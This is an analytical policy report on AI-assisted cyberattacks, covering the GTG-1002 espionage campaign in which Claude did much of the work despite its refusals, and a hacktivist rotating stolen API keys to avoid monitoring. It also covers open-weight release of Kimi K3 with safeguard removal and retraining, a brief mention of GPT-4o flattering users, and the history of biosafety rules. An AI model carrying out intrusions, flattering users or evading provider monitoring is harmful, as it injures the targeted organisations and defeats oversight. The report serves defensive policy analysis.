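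Klein also explained the attribution to China. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, its targets matched the interests of China's Ministry of State Security, and its members worked office hours and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. He said there was further evidence he could not reveal. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose developer was likely to notice them. She speculated that they wanted to be seen, but this is hard to test.

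The claim that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work also deserves some caution, because it depends on what counts as work. In one stage of an attack that Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes, so the operator's share of the time was between about 1% and 14%. But Klein told CyberScoop that people had built the framework, and that this was the hardest part of the whole system. A percentage based only on the attacks leaves that effort out. The House Committee on Homeland Security used the more cautious phrase "AI-assisted, partially autonomous" when it invited Anthropic to testify (*Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony*, 2025).

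Anthropic also corrected its public summary the day after publication. It had claimed that Claude made thousands of requests per second at the peak of the attack, but the actual figure was thousands of requests in total, often several per second. The error doesn't undermine the rest of the account, but outside reviewers with access to the data would probably have caught it.

The saving in labour matters even if the critics are right that the techniques were ordinary. Graham preliminarily estimated that Claude did the work of a ten-person team managed by one operator. If that is roughly correct, a group with ten skilled hackers could run many more campaigns, although each campaign would still need a person to make decisions and a framework to run on.

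### What monitoring, threat reports and sharing can see

Account monitoring caught GTG-1002 after Claude's refusals had failed to stop it. Monitoring can combine evidence from many requests, which a refusal cannot do. But a company sees only the traffic to its own models, and it usually can't tell whether a system's owner has agreed to have it tested. If it bans accounts too readily, it will cut off security professionals who find weaknesses before criminals do. Asking customers who do penetration testing for proof of permission, a form of trusted access, could reduce this problem. Even after a ban, an attacker can open new accounts, switch to another company or run an open-weight model where no provider can see the activity.

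Threat reports let other companies and possible victims learn from what one developer has found. In August, Anthropic (2025) had described an earlier criminal operation in which people directed Claude Code more closely, and said it planned to publish such reports regularly. The next report after the one on GTG-1002, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), came out ten months later, in September 2026. That is a long wait for anyone outside the private sharing arrangements, because attackers can change their methods within weeks.

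These reports also can't show how common misuse is. Anthropic says it chose its 2026 cases because they were notable and new, and no company can report an operation it failed to notice. Developers have a commercial interest in appearing vigilant. Their reports would be easier to judge if they included figures for the whole period, such as how many operations the developer stopped and how long each ran before the developer noticed it.

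Organisations can fill in some of what each one misses by sharing information. An AI company may see an attack being prepared, while the target sees only the break-in. Outsiders sometimes notice misuse first. For example, Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from a group that investigates the mercenary company Wagner.

In his testimony, Graham asked for stronger channels between AI developers and the US government, like those that already exist for critical infrastructure. At the same hearing, Representative Shri Thanedar called for a ten-year extension of a 2015 law, due to expire the following month, that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. Without that protection, a company may withhold information for fear of a lawsuit. Some laws now require developers to report serious incidents, but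 much of the sharing described here is voluntary.

Sharing also has limits, because someone has to notice an operation first and technical indicators go out of date. One Russian espionage group in the 2026 report used AI agents to check whether security products recognised its malware and to rebuild it automatically if they did. Indicators based on the old files would have been of little use against the new ones.

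### A hacktivist with stolen keys

By September 2026, Anthropic had reported that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. One attacker, which Anthropic calls GTG-50029, was a lone French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The hacktivist tracked 42 targets and broke into at least 14, taking about 140,000 records, including users' political opinions, from one political campaign platform. The hacktivist also built a dark web search engine that let visitors search by name for people affiliated with the targeted political movement.

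GTG-1002, a well-resourced state-sponsored group, is confirmed to have broken into only a handful of its roughly 30 targets. The comparison with the hacktivist is loose, because a large technology company is presumably much harder to break into than a small party's website. But according to Anthropic, campaigns like the hacktivist's would have required many skilled people just a year earlier.

The hacktivist was also harder to spot. The campaign ran for a month on stolen API keys, which are codes that let software use an AI model and charge a customer's account. The hacktivist switched between keys, mixing malicious requests with the owners' ordinary traffic. The accounts belonged to real customers with normal histories, so monitoring that looks for suspicious customers would have found little to flag. Blocking a stolen key can also interrupt an innocent business. The key's owner may be better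 placed than the AI company to notice something wrong, for example from an unexpectedly large bill.

Such attacks give AI companies a reason to share findings quickly. Another group in the 2026 report, GTG-50020, broke into an AI vendor, stole its keys for models from several providers, and used them to continue attacking the vendor and other targets. If the first provider to discover such a theft alerts the others, they can cancel the stolen keys to their own models before the attackers switch to those keys.

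Anthropic's public reporting has improved in at least one respect. For several of the 2026 cases it published indicators of compromise, which Beaumont had criticised it for leaving out. It also reported that the attackers in its cyber cases had used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and that it had found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. It credits safeguards on the newer models with greatly reducing their ability to do harmful cyber tasks, but its finding about Fable and Mythos covers only activity that it detected.

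In several of the most serious break-ins in the 2026 report, a person directed every step. An evaluation that measures only how much of an attack a model can carry out alone would therefore underestimate how much the model can help a skilled hacker who stays in charge.

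## Kimi K3 and the release of model weights

Account monitoring cannot detect hackers who run open-weight models on their own machines. A clean test result assumes, among other things, that evaluators tested the version people will use and that it will not change afterwards. Both assumptions are especially doubtful for open-weight models. The Chinese model Kimi K3 is a useful case because British and American government evaluators tested it just before its developer published the weights.

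Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, began offering K3 on 16 July 2026 through its own products and programming interface. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open model so far, according to thezvi's *On Kimi K3*. For eleven days K3 was in effect a closed model, because users sent their requests to Moonshot, which could filter them, change the model or switch it off. On 27 July Moonshot published the weights, a technical report and some of its software for running AI models, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. The custom licence allows other companies to run K3 on their own computers, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

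### The test before publication

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3's hacking ability while only Moonshot was running it. CAISI (2026) released their joint results on 23 July, a week after K3 became available and four days before its weights were released.

One test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. In another test, ExploitBench, a model has to turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 scored 32% and the leading American models 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never achieved the most severe outcome, running code of the attacker's choice on the target,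 while the leading American models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws. On both tests, K3 outperformed GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model for hacking a month earlier.

K3's average results understate what it could do for an attacker who keeps trying. K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. With so few attempts, the 95% interval for K3's true completion rate runs from about 0.3% to 45%. But the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the evaluators gave K3 initial access. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own if someone directed it and gave it such access.

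The institutes had switched off the outer safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out attacks. The exercise was therefore also a rough safeguard evaluation, and K3 did badly, although CAISI gives no figure for how often it refused. The institutes ran only a few tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model. All of them concerned hacking, so the results don't cover biological weapons.

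It is impressive that two governments published a joint assessment within a week. But their institutes could only warn people, since neither could delay a Chinese company's release, and Moonshot published the weights on the planned date. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* later found K3 substantially more reliable in long attacks than the open-weight models Irregular had tested before.

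### What changes when the weights come out

Anyone with a model's weights and enough computing power can remove its safeguards. That matters less for K3 than for a model with strong safeguards, because K3's safeguards were not stopping much. Other changes matter more for K3.

People who have a model's weights can add abilities by training it further. In October, Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as K3 with much more post-training, the stage in which developers improve a model that has already learned from its main body of text. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, and K3.1 Pro solved 81%. Nobody has independently checked these figures. If they are roughly right, the July evaluation was a poor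 guide to what a well-funded group could build from K3's weights by the autumn. Few groups have Moonshot's staff and computers, but a hostile state might.

K3.1 Pro would have been even better at hacking if Moonshot had not removed material related to cyberattacks from its training data. A version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, 9.5 points more than K3.1 Pro. Removing the material therefore reduced a possible 57-point gain by about a sixth. Someone with the published weights and suitable data could try to train the missing ability back in.

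It may be hard to do much better than this in cybersecurity. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evidence for filtering training data is strongest where developers remove material on a whole field of science or engineering. Several teams have greatly reduced what models know about dangerous biology this way, though one attempt on an OpenAI model was ineffective. Whether filtering can separate attack from defence in cybersecurity is an open question, because both draw on much the same knowledge.

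Moonshot also cannot monitor or recall copies of K3 that people run themselves. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. When a 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter its users and encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had more than three million downloads a month.

### How far open models lag behind

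All this would be less urgent if open-weight models were years behind closed ones, because defenders would have time to prepare. Zhang cites an Epoch AI estimate that they trail by six months to a year in general ability. The gap in hacking now appears to be shorter. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compares two Chinese open-weight models with the closed models that had performed about as well. AISI tests models on short tasks, each for a particular skill, and on simulated networks that require a long attack.

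| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |

DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the simulated network than even a closed model released seven months earlier that was not among the best of its time. AISI puts the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It considers the network comparison weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. thezvi guessed that K3's general ability lags by about six months, and at least four, but added that the months are "denser now". A shorter lag can still be a large difference in ability if closed models are improving faster.

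AISI calls the lag a preparation time, during which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. The lag also limits how long restrictions on closed models can help. If a company lets only selected defenders use a new model, and an open-weight model matches it six months later, the restriction gives them six months at most. That is long enough to repair widely used software if people start at once, but probably too short for a hospital or a water company that replaces its computers every ten years.

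AISI warns against projecting the lag forward. In April 2026, the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. If the lag stayed constant, open-weight models would match them between August and November. K3 had clearly not matched them in July, and Moonshot says that K3.1 Pro is still behind the best closed models.

Restrictions could also lengthen the lag. Developers can catch up through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. thezvi believes that K3 owes part of its ability to distillation from Claude, and The Decoder suggests that distillation might explain why K3 did so much worse on hacking and mathematics than on popular benchmarks. If they are right, a closed model that few people can use is harder to copy, and rivals might need longer than 4 to 7 months to match it. However, some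 experts doubt the White House's claim that Moonshot built K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable, according to Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI*.

The open models are cheaper to run. AISI estimated that one long attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker using a weaker but cheaper model can therefore afford many more attempts.

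### The case for publishing weights

The low cost is also a good reason to publish weights, because it helps defenders with limited budgets. A bank can run an open-weight model on its own computers and search its software for flaws without sending confidential code to another company. Moonshot argues that open models can help more organisations secure older systems that get little attention, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Closed models may be less useful for this work, since their filters can block defenders as well as attackers.

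Some safety research requires access to a model's weights because the researcher has to look inside the model. AISI's Model Transparency team uses open-weight models for part of its work. Access to the weights also lets outsiders check a developer's claims directly.

Publishing weights also helps smaller companies compete. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that American export controls limit Chinese laboratories' access to advanced chips, so a company like Moonshot may not have enough hardware to serve everyone who wants its model. If it publishes the weights, other companies can serve the model, and Moonshot's influence still grows. Customers also become somewhat less dependent on a few suppliers, who could otherwise raise prices or withdraw a model that a business relies on. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*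 recognises that keeping some models closed could hold back open science or concentrate a great deal of power.

It is less clear whether openness favours defenders overall. Zhang points out that an attacker needs only one working exploit, while a defender has to guard every way in, and cites early polling in which experts lean towards attackers having the advantage in the short term. The balance may also differ by field. A software company can often fix a flaw within days of learning about it, but nobody can make people immune to a new virus that quickly. Publishing a model might therefore be acceptable given its hacking ability but not given its knowledge of viruses.

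### Is marginal risk the right test?

Defenders of open release often argue from marginal risk, which is the danger a model adds beyond that of tools people already have. This is the right place to start, because if withholding a model would not make attacks harder, society would lose the model's benefits and gain no protection.

Whether an open model gives attackers something new depends heavily on which existing tools it is compared with. Moonshot says it aims not to release weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Comparing an open model with the best closed models is too lenient, because those models have safeguards and some are available only to approved users. An open model can be well behind them and still give criminals something new. The better comparison is with what attackers can already use without restrictions. K3.1 Pro seems to meet that standard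 too, at least on Moonshot's figures, because DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash had scored 85.7% on the same exploit test.

In July, K3 was the strongest open-weight model on the institutes' hacking tests, and it scored only 33.3% on Moonshot's. By late October, a developer could publish a model that scored 81% and fairly claim to be adding little risk. Because each developer can compare its model with a competitor's last release, the total risk can grow even if every release looks harmless. If each new model were 10% more dangerous than the one before, the danger after ten releases would be about 2.6 times what it was at the start (1.1^10).

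If K3.1 Pro adds little risk because V4.1-Flash already exists, it may also add little benefit for defenders for the same reason. A fair test would compare the extra risk with the extra benefit, measuring both against the models available on a fixed date as well as against last month's models. A limit on absolute danger would still be necessary, because small increases in risk can otherwise add up to any level of danger.

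*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) goes some way towards this. It uses marginal risk to decide how much testing a release needs, but also asks developers to review periodically whether accumulated progress has changed the right threshold. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, produced the framework jointly with Z.AI, which makes the GLM models. The framework calls for lower capability thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones, even though Z.AI has a commercial interest in open release.

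### Testing altered versions and naming the attacker

Tse and colleagues want developers to test the most dangerous version of a model that someone else could make from it. The developer would privately train a copy for misuse and measure how dangerous it becomes before deciding whether to publish the original. This addresses the gap between the model that is tested and the one in use.

OpenAI tested how tampering could affect gpt-oss before publishing it in August 2025. Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of o3, then OpenAI's leading closed model, on questions about practical biology and troubleshooting. OpenAI concluded that publishing the model could add new capabilities relevant to biological risk, but published it anyway. Other open models were already performing about as well at the time.

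A test like this can still miss alterations that an attacker finds later. According to the Singapore Consensus, it remains unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

Developers also need to decide whose alterations to imitate. Zhang proposes describing an attacker by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The developer would fix this description before testing, much as medical researchers register a trial before they see its results, so it could not dismiss a worrying result afterwards by calling the attacker unrealistic. The descriptions would also make two companies' results easier to compare, because a model that is safe against an amateur working for a weekend may be unsafe against a funded team working for a year.

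For open weights, though, separate profiles for amateurs and skilled teams can mislead. Tse and colleagues note that a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and republish it, after which ordinary users only have to download the result. The amateur then benefits from the team's skill and money. A developer should therefore test what an amateur can do with the version the team could produce, rather than the original.

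### Slower releases and duties for hosts

Under staged release, a developer gives access to a few trusted testers, then to the public through its own service, and publishes the weights last. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3, citing the risk of misuse. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Moonshot also served K3 before publishing the weights, but only for eleven days. That left hardly any time to train and test altered versions, and the publication date was already fixed. For K3.1 Pro, Moonshot allowed twelve days, from 23 October to a planned release by 4 November.

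Delaying release of the weights by a month or two would have little effect on most users, since they could use the model through the developer's service in the meantime. But the delay would do little for the public unless the developer had said beforehand which results would make it postpone or cancel publication. Alternatively, the developer could let only approved users download the weights. This would keep many of the benefits for research, but a single leak would make the model permanently public.

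Governments could require such steps, but only from developers they have power over. Semafor's article argues that trying to enforce a ban on open models would be futile and that countries should prepare for people being able to use powerful models without guardrails. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) advises the UK not to follow if the United States tightens its restrictions on Chinese AI, and criticizes some of the existing measures for doing very little to govern what the technology can do. China has more direct power over its own developers. In October it proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools that find software flaws. The rules were still in draft, and it is uncertain how they would apply to a general model that is good at both.

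Governments could also regulate the companies that host models. Some hosts store weights for others to download, and others run the models for paying customers. Few people own the hardware to run a model the size of K3, so most of its users will need a company to run it for them. That company could check customers' identities, monitor for misuse and refuse to run copies with the safeguards removed, which would restore much of the control over use that is lost when weights are released. A rule against running such copies would target models like the two altered ones in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, which complied with nearly every request. The rule would not reach a state with its own data centre or a host in a country without the rule, and more people will be able to afford the hardware to run smaller models themselves.

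The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published on 15 October 2026, also lists distributors, alongside AI developers and governments, among those whose mistakes could contribute to an attack. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a failure has happened and work out what led to it. Stephen Casper and his co-authors end theirs with nine predictions, intended to be falsifiable, about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack may occur. Checking them could be difficult if the attackers ran an open-weight model privately. OpenAI still had the chat logs after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, but investigators of such an attack would have to find the attackers' machines and hope that the records were still there.

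## Early rules for genetic engineering and dangerous pathogens

Biologists had to set rules for a technology of unknown danger half a century before AI developers did. In the early 1970s they learned to cut DNA out of one organism and join it to the DNA of another, producing recombinant DNA. Nobody knew whether organisms carrying it could make people ill. Scientists halted some of the work, agreed on provisional rules, and loosened them as evidence came in. Since 2011 the US government has tried to control a narrower field, research that makes pathogens more dangerous, but has had much more trouble finding rules that last.

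### A voluntary halt in 1974

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned one of the experiments that first raised concerns about genetic engineering. He wanted to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into the bacterium *E. coli*. Biologists liked *E. coli* because it grew easily and they understood it better than almost any other species, according to Invention & Technology's *The Dna Dilemma*. But it also lives in the human gut, and other scientists feared that laboratory workers might pick up the altered bacteria and develop cancer, so Berg postponed the experiment.

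Scientists at a 1973 conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into such hazards, and Berg became chairman of a committee on them. In July 1974, the committee published an open letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asking scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. For experiments with DNA from animals themselves, the committee asked only for care. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to study the hazards and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

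The committee admitted that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the halt would delay some worthwhile experiments and perhaps end others. It said the halt should end once scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. AI developers who add biological safeguards because they "cannot rule out" danger have set no such end point.

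Many scientists protested the halt, but all of them observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Nobody inspected laboratories, so this claim can only mean that no breach came to light. The lack of known breaches is still fairly good evidence that scientists complied, because few laboratories could do the work and a scientist who broke the halt would have had trouble publishing the results.

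### Asilomar and the four levels of containment

In February 1975 about 150 scientists from several countries met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide whether the halt should end. The organisers published their conclusions that year. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, recommended that most of the work go ahead under safeguards, which should be strict at first and change as scientists learned more. Containment should "match, as closely as possible, the estimated risk". They set out four levels:

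| Estimated risk | Experiments | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Scientists can assess the hazard accurately and expect very little | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | The organism is new, but evidence suggests it is no more harmful or harder to treat | Entry for staff only, safety cabinets for work that releases droplets |
| Moderate | The work may well produce something that causes disease or ecological damage | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs in, weakened bacteria |
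| High | The resulting organism could do severe harm | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated waste and air, thoroughly tested weakened bacteria |

The organisers had almost no data for assigning experiments to these levels, so they relied on what they knew of biology and admitted that the first estimates would be "difficult and intuitive". They judged that DNA from warm-blooded animals, especially primates, was more likely to contain a virus that could infect people, so they assigned most experiments with it to the moderate level. They usually assigned experiments with DNA from frogs or fish to the low level. The organisers called these assignments interim and expected to raise some and lower others.

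Geneticists at the meeting made it easier to let the work resume when they realised that they could breed bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. If such bacteria escaped, they would die and the foreign DNA would probably spread no further. The organisers thought this could make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude if researchers rigorously tested the weakened bacteria before relying on them.

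The organisers also wanted scientists to postpone copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, copying DNA containing toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make harmful products. They listed what they did not know, such as how well laboratory bacteria survive in the wild. Molecular biologists did not usually study such things, so the organisers asked for joint research with people who did.

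### The NIH guidelines and their relaxation

NIH turned these recommendations into guidelines in June 1976. It kept four levels of physical containment, added grades of weakened bacteria, and prohibited the most worrying experiments. Any institution that wanted NIH money for this research had to comply.

Researchers then tested some of the fears. In one set of experiments, NIH scientists put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in mice into *E. coli* and exposed mice to the bacteria. The virus was far less able to infect mice in this form than on its own. NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most recombinant DNA experiments or left them under ordinary laboratory precautions.

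No epidemic followed, but this does not show whether the precautions prevented one or the danger was always small. The mouse experiments suggest that the danger was small, at least for that kind of virus. If so, the early rules delayed some research but gave scientists time to find out that most of it could safely go ahead. The delay seems reasonable given what they learned, though a scientist who lost two years of work might disagree.

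### Why the rules held, and what they left out

Few laboratories could do recombinant DNA work in 1974, so a small committee could reach nearly all of them. Most American researchers in the field depended on NIH funding, which NIH could withhold to enforce its rules. Commercial pressure was low because the technique had no practical application yet. Strict initial rules were also easier to accept because scientists could expect NIH to loosen any that proved unnecessary.

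The rules did little about people who meant harm. The 1974 letter and the Asilomar statement deal with accidents, such as an organism escaping or a worker becoming infected, and don't discuss anyone building a dangerous organism on purpose. A weapons laboratory had no reason to follow the rules and wait to work with toxin genes. In the same period, the Soviet Union was building up a secret biological weapons programme that would use the new genetic methods.

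The guidelines also left out privately funded laboratories. They still bind only institutions that receive NIH support, according to NIH's (2026) comparison of current and proposed rules. Many companies that were not bound by the guidelines followed them voluntarily, partly to reassure the public.

A less obvious gap is that the guidelines cover only a technique, so they don't apply to a laboratory that grows a natural virus without altering its genes, however deadly the virus. In August 2026, NIH proposed replacing them with a policy covering all biohazards, including natural pathogens, toxins and prions, while reducing paperwork for low-risk work, according to its *Request for Comment* (2026). The new policy would still apply only to institutions that NIH supports.

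### The bird flu experiments and the list of 2012

In 2011 two teams, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, announced that they had made H5N1 bird flu viruses that could pass between ferrets through the air. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it has killed about half of those known to have caught it. Ferrets catch and spread flu much as people do, so the results suggested that a natural virus might one day start a human pandemic. The viruses now held in the two laboratories might also start one. Scientists call such work gain-of-function research because it gives a pathogen a new or stronger ability. This research can help scientists recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses and prepare vaccines.

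A federal advisory board first asked the journals to leave out key details, then reversed its advice after seeing revised papers, and both papers appeared in 2012. Yandell recounts in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that flu researchers meanwhile voluntarily halted this work until January 2013 to allow time for discussion. Researchers observed the halt, as they had in 1974. But the 1974 committee had asked scientists to stop before they did the worrying experiments, while the flu researchers stopped after two teams had finished theirs, so their halt could only delay further experiments.

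The US government's first general rule for such research, issued in March 2012, required extra review for federally funded projects that used one of 15 named agents and toxins and could be expected to produce one of seven effects, such as making the agent easier to spread. The list included bird flu, anthrax, Ebola and smallpox. It left out coronaviruses, including the one that caused the SARS outbreak of 2003.

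The government soon needed broader rules. In October 2014, after federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox, the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or easier to spread through the air. The pause lasted three years while officials designed a review process. From December 2017, a federal panel weighed the risks and benefits of proposed research expected to create a pathogen that could spread widely and cause severe disease in people. The panel reviewed only a handful of projects, partly because the funding agencies decided which ones to send.

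### Horsepox

While officials were working on that process, a team at the University of Alberta in Canada used DNA pieces ordered from a company to rebuild horsepox, a relative of smallpox that scientists believe has disappeared from nature. An American drug company paid for the work, hoping to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Horsepox is not known to harm people, but the experiment alarmed critics because it suggested that a small team could also bring back smallpox, which killed hundreds of millions of people before doctors eradicated it.

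The American rules did not cover this project because horsepox was not on the 2012 list, the money was private, and the laboratory was in another country. Adding horsepox to the list would not have changed that, because the other two reasons would still have applied.

A 2022 press report, excerpted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *COVID research transparency* (2022), noted that research without government money did not have to follow the government's rules. Experts knew about this gap. Karmella Haynes, a member of the federal advisory board on biosecurity, agreed that a broadly applicable policy would be ideal, but said that how to enforce one was "beyond our charge".

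The gap in the list is easier to close. The table below shows how each US policy would probably have treated the horsepox work if the federal government had funded it.

| Policy | What triggered review or a ban | Horsepox with federal money |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | One of 15 listed agents and one of seven effects | Not covered |
| 2017 | Creating a pathogen likely to spread widely and cause severe human disease | Probably not covered |
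| 2024 | A longer list, plus work on pathogens with pandemic potential, including extinct ones | Arguable |
| 2026 | Any agent, one of seven outcomes, and possible serious harm to society | Probably banned |

### From the 2024 policy to the 2026 ban

The Biden administration issued the 2024 policy after the COVID-19 pandemic drew attention to US-funded studies of bat viruses in Wuhan. The policy required special review of more experiments than before, but fewer than officials first proposed, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter controls, gave it an A minus. He found it clearer and more specific than the old guidance but regretted that the public would not get detailed information about the risky projects, Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported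 in the New York Times.

Nobody learned much about how that policy worked in practice. On 5 May 2025, a day before it was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it and to suspend federally funded research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function work. Experts complained that the order was vague and could stop useful, low-risk studies. Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

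The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came more than a year later and is dated 20 July. It bans federal money for experiments that seek, achieve or have a "substantial risk" of achieving any of seven outcomes, if serious harm to society could follow. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful, easier to spread, resistant to treatment or able to infect new species, and recreating an extinct agent. The ban also covers mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life, which some scientists fear could threaten all other life.

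If an experiment merely has the potential for such an outcome, a new independent board reviews it and advises the funding agency. The board is meant to fix the weakness of the 2017 process. NIH director Jay Bhattacharya wrote that agencies could no longer mark their own homework, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*.

The ban departs from the approach at Asilomar, where the organisers let scientists do most risky experiments if the laboratory was secure enough. The 2026 policy bans dangerous gain-of-function research in every laboratory, however secure. A team with a borderline project must plan safeguards to ensure that no such research takes place. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology argued in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country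 should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a halt to research that prevents and treats disease.

A ban is easy to defend for a virus that could start a pandemic, because even the best laboratories have accidents and a single escape might be irreversible. Critics have a better case when they object that the ban might cover too much else.

### Lists or outcomes

A list is easy to apply. Under the 2012 policy, a laboratory manager could compare a project with 15 names in a minute, and two managers would nearly always agree. But officials can list only the dangers they have thought of, and the list goes out of date when scientists discover a virus or invent a method. A researcher can also avoid the policy by working with a close relative of a listed agent.

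Rules based on outcomes avoid this problem because they apply to organisms that nobody has made yet, but they require researchers to predict results. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, objects that researchers do experiments to find out what will happen, so they can't always know the results in advance. The bird flu teams meant to make their viruses spread, so an outcome rule would easily have covered their work. Such a rule is harder to apply to a study that might have the same result by accident.

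The 2026 policy asks researchers to sort experiments by likelihood without giving numbers. An outcome that experts think possible but "highly unlikely" does not count. One with a "non-trivial likelihood" sends the project to the board, and a "substantial risk" rules out federal money. Two scientists could both put the chance of a dangerous result at 5% and still disagree about which rule applies. Researchers must also consider risks that are "biological, physical, technological, informational, epistemic, etc." Lipsitch said the ways officials might apply the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

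The penalties encourage universities to read vague words broadly. A researcher or institution that fails to report a dangerous result can lose federal life science funding for up to five years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a university holds 200 federal grants and one of its virologists wants another for a five-year project. The project would add 5 grant-years of research, but if it led to a violation and the government applied the maximum penalty to the whole university, the university would lose 200 × 5 = 1,000 grant-years. The university would therefore do best to refuse any project with more than about a 0.5% chance (5 ÷ 1,000) of bringing that penalty. The government may never punish a whole university for one project, but the university's lawyers can't count on that.

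The pauses already in force suggest that this is more than a theoretical worry. 虎嗅网 reports that about half of the 40 NIH projects suspended since 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and usually responds to antibiotics. Some of the others study antibodies and do not use pathogens directly. NIH may have unpublished reasons for the suspensions, but these projects are unlikely to cause the next pandemic.

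Agencies had until mid-November 2026 to explain how they would apply the policy. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes with notices up to 16 November, still listed the suspended research as paused until NIH sets its own requirements. Officials have similarly changed the rules on mail-order DNA. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) found that the promised guidance for those rules was also missing shortly before the deadline.

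Officials could combine a list with a general description of dangerous outcomes. The list would settle ordinary cases quickly, and a board would apply the description to whatever the list missed. The board could publish its decisions, which would make later hard cases easier to decide. The 2024 policy came close to this, and Lipsitch gave it an A minus for clarity, which is slight evidence in favour of the approach. The 2026 policy requires the new board to report its recommendations every year, so the policy's meaning may become clearer with use.

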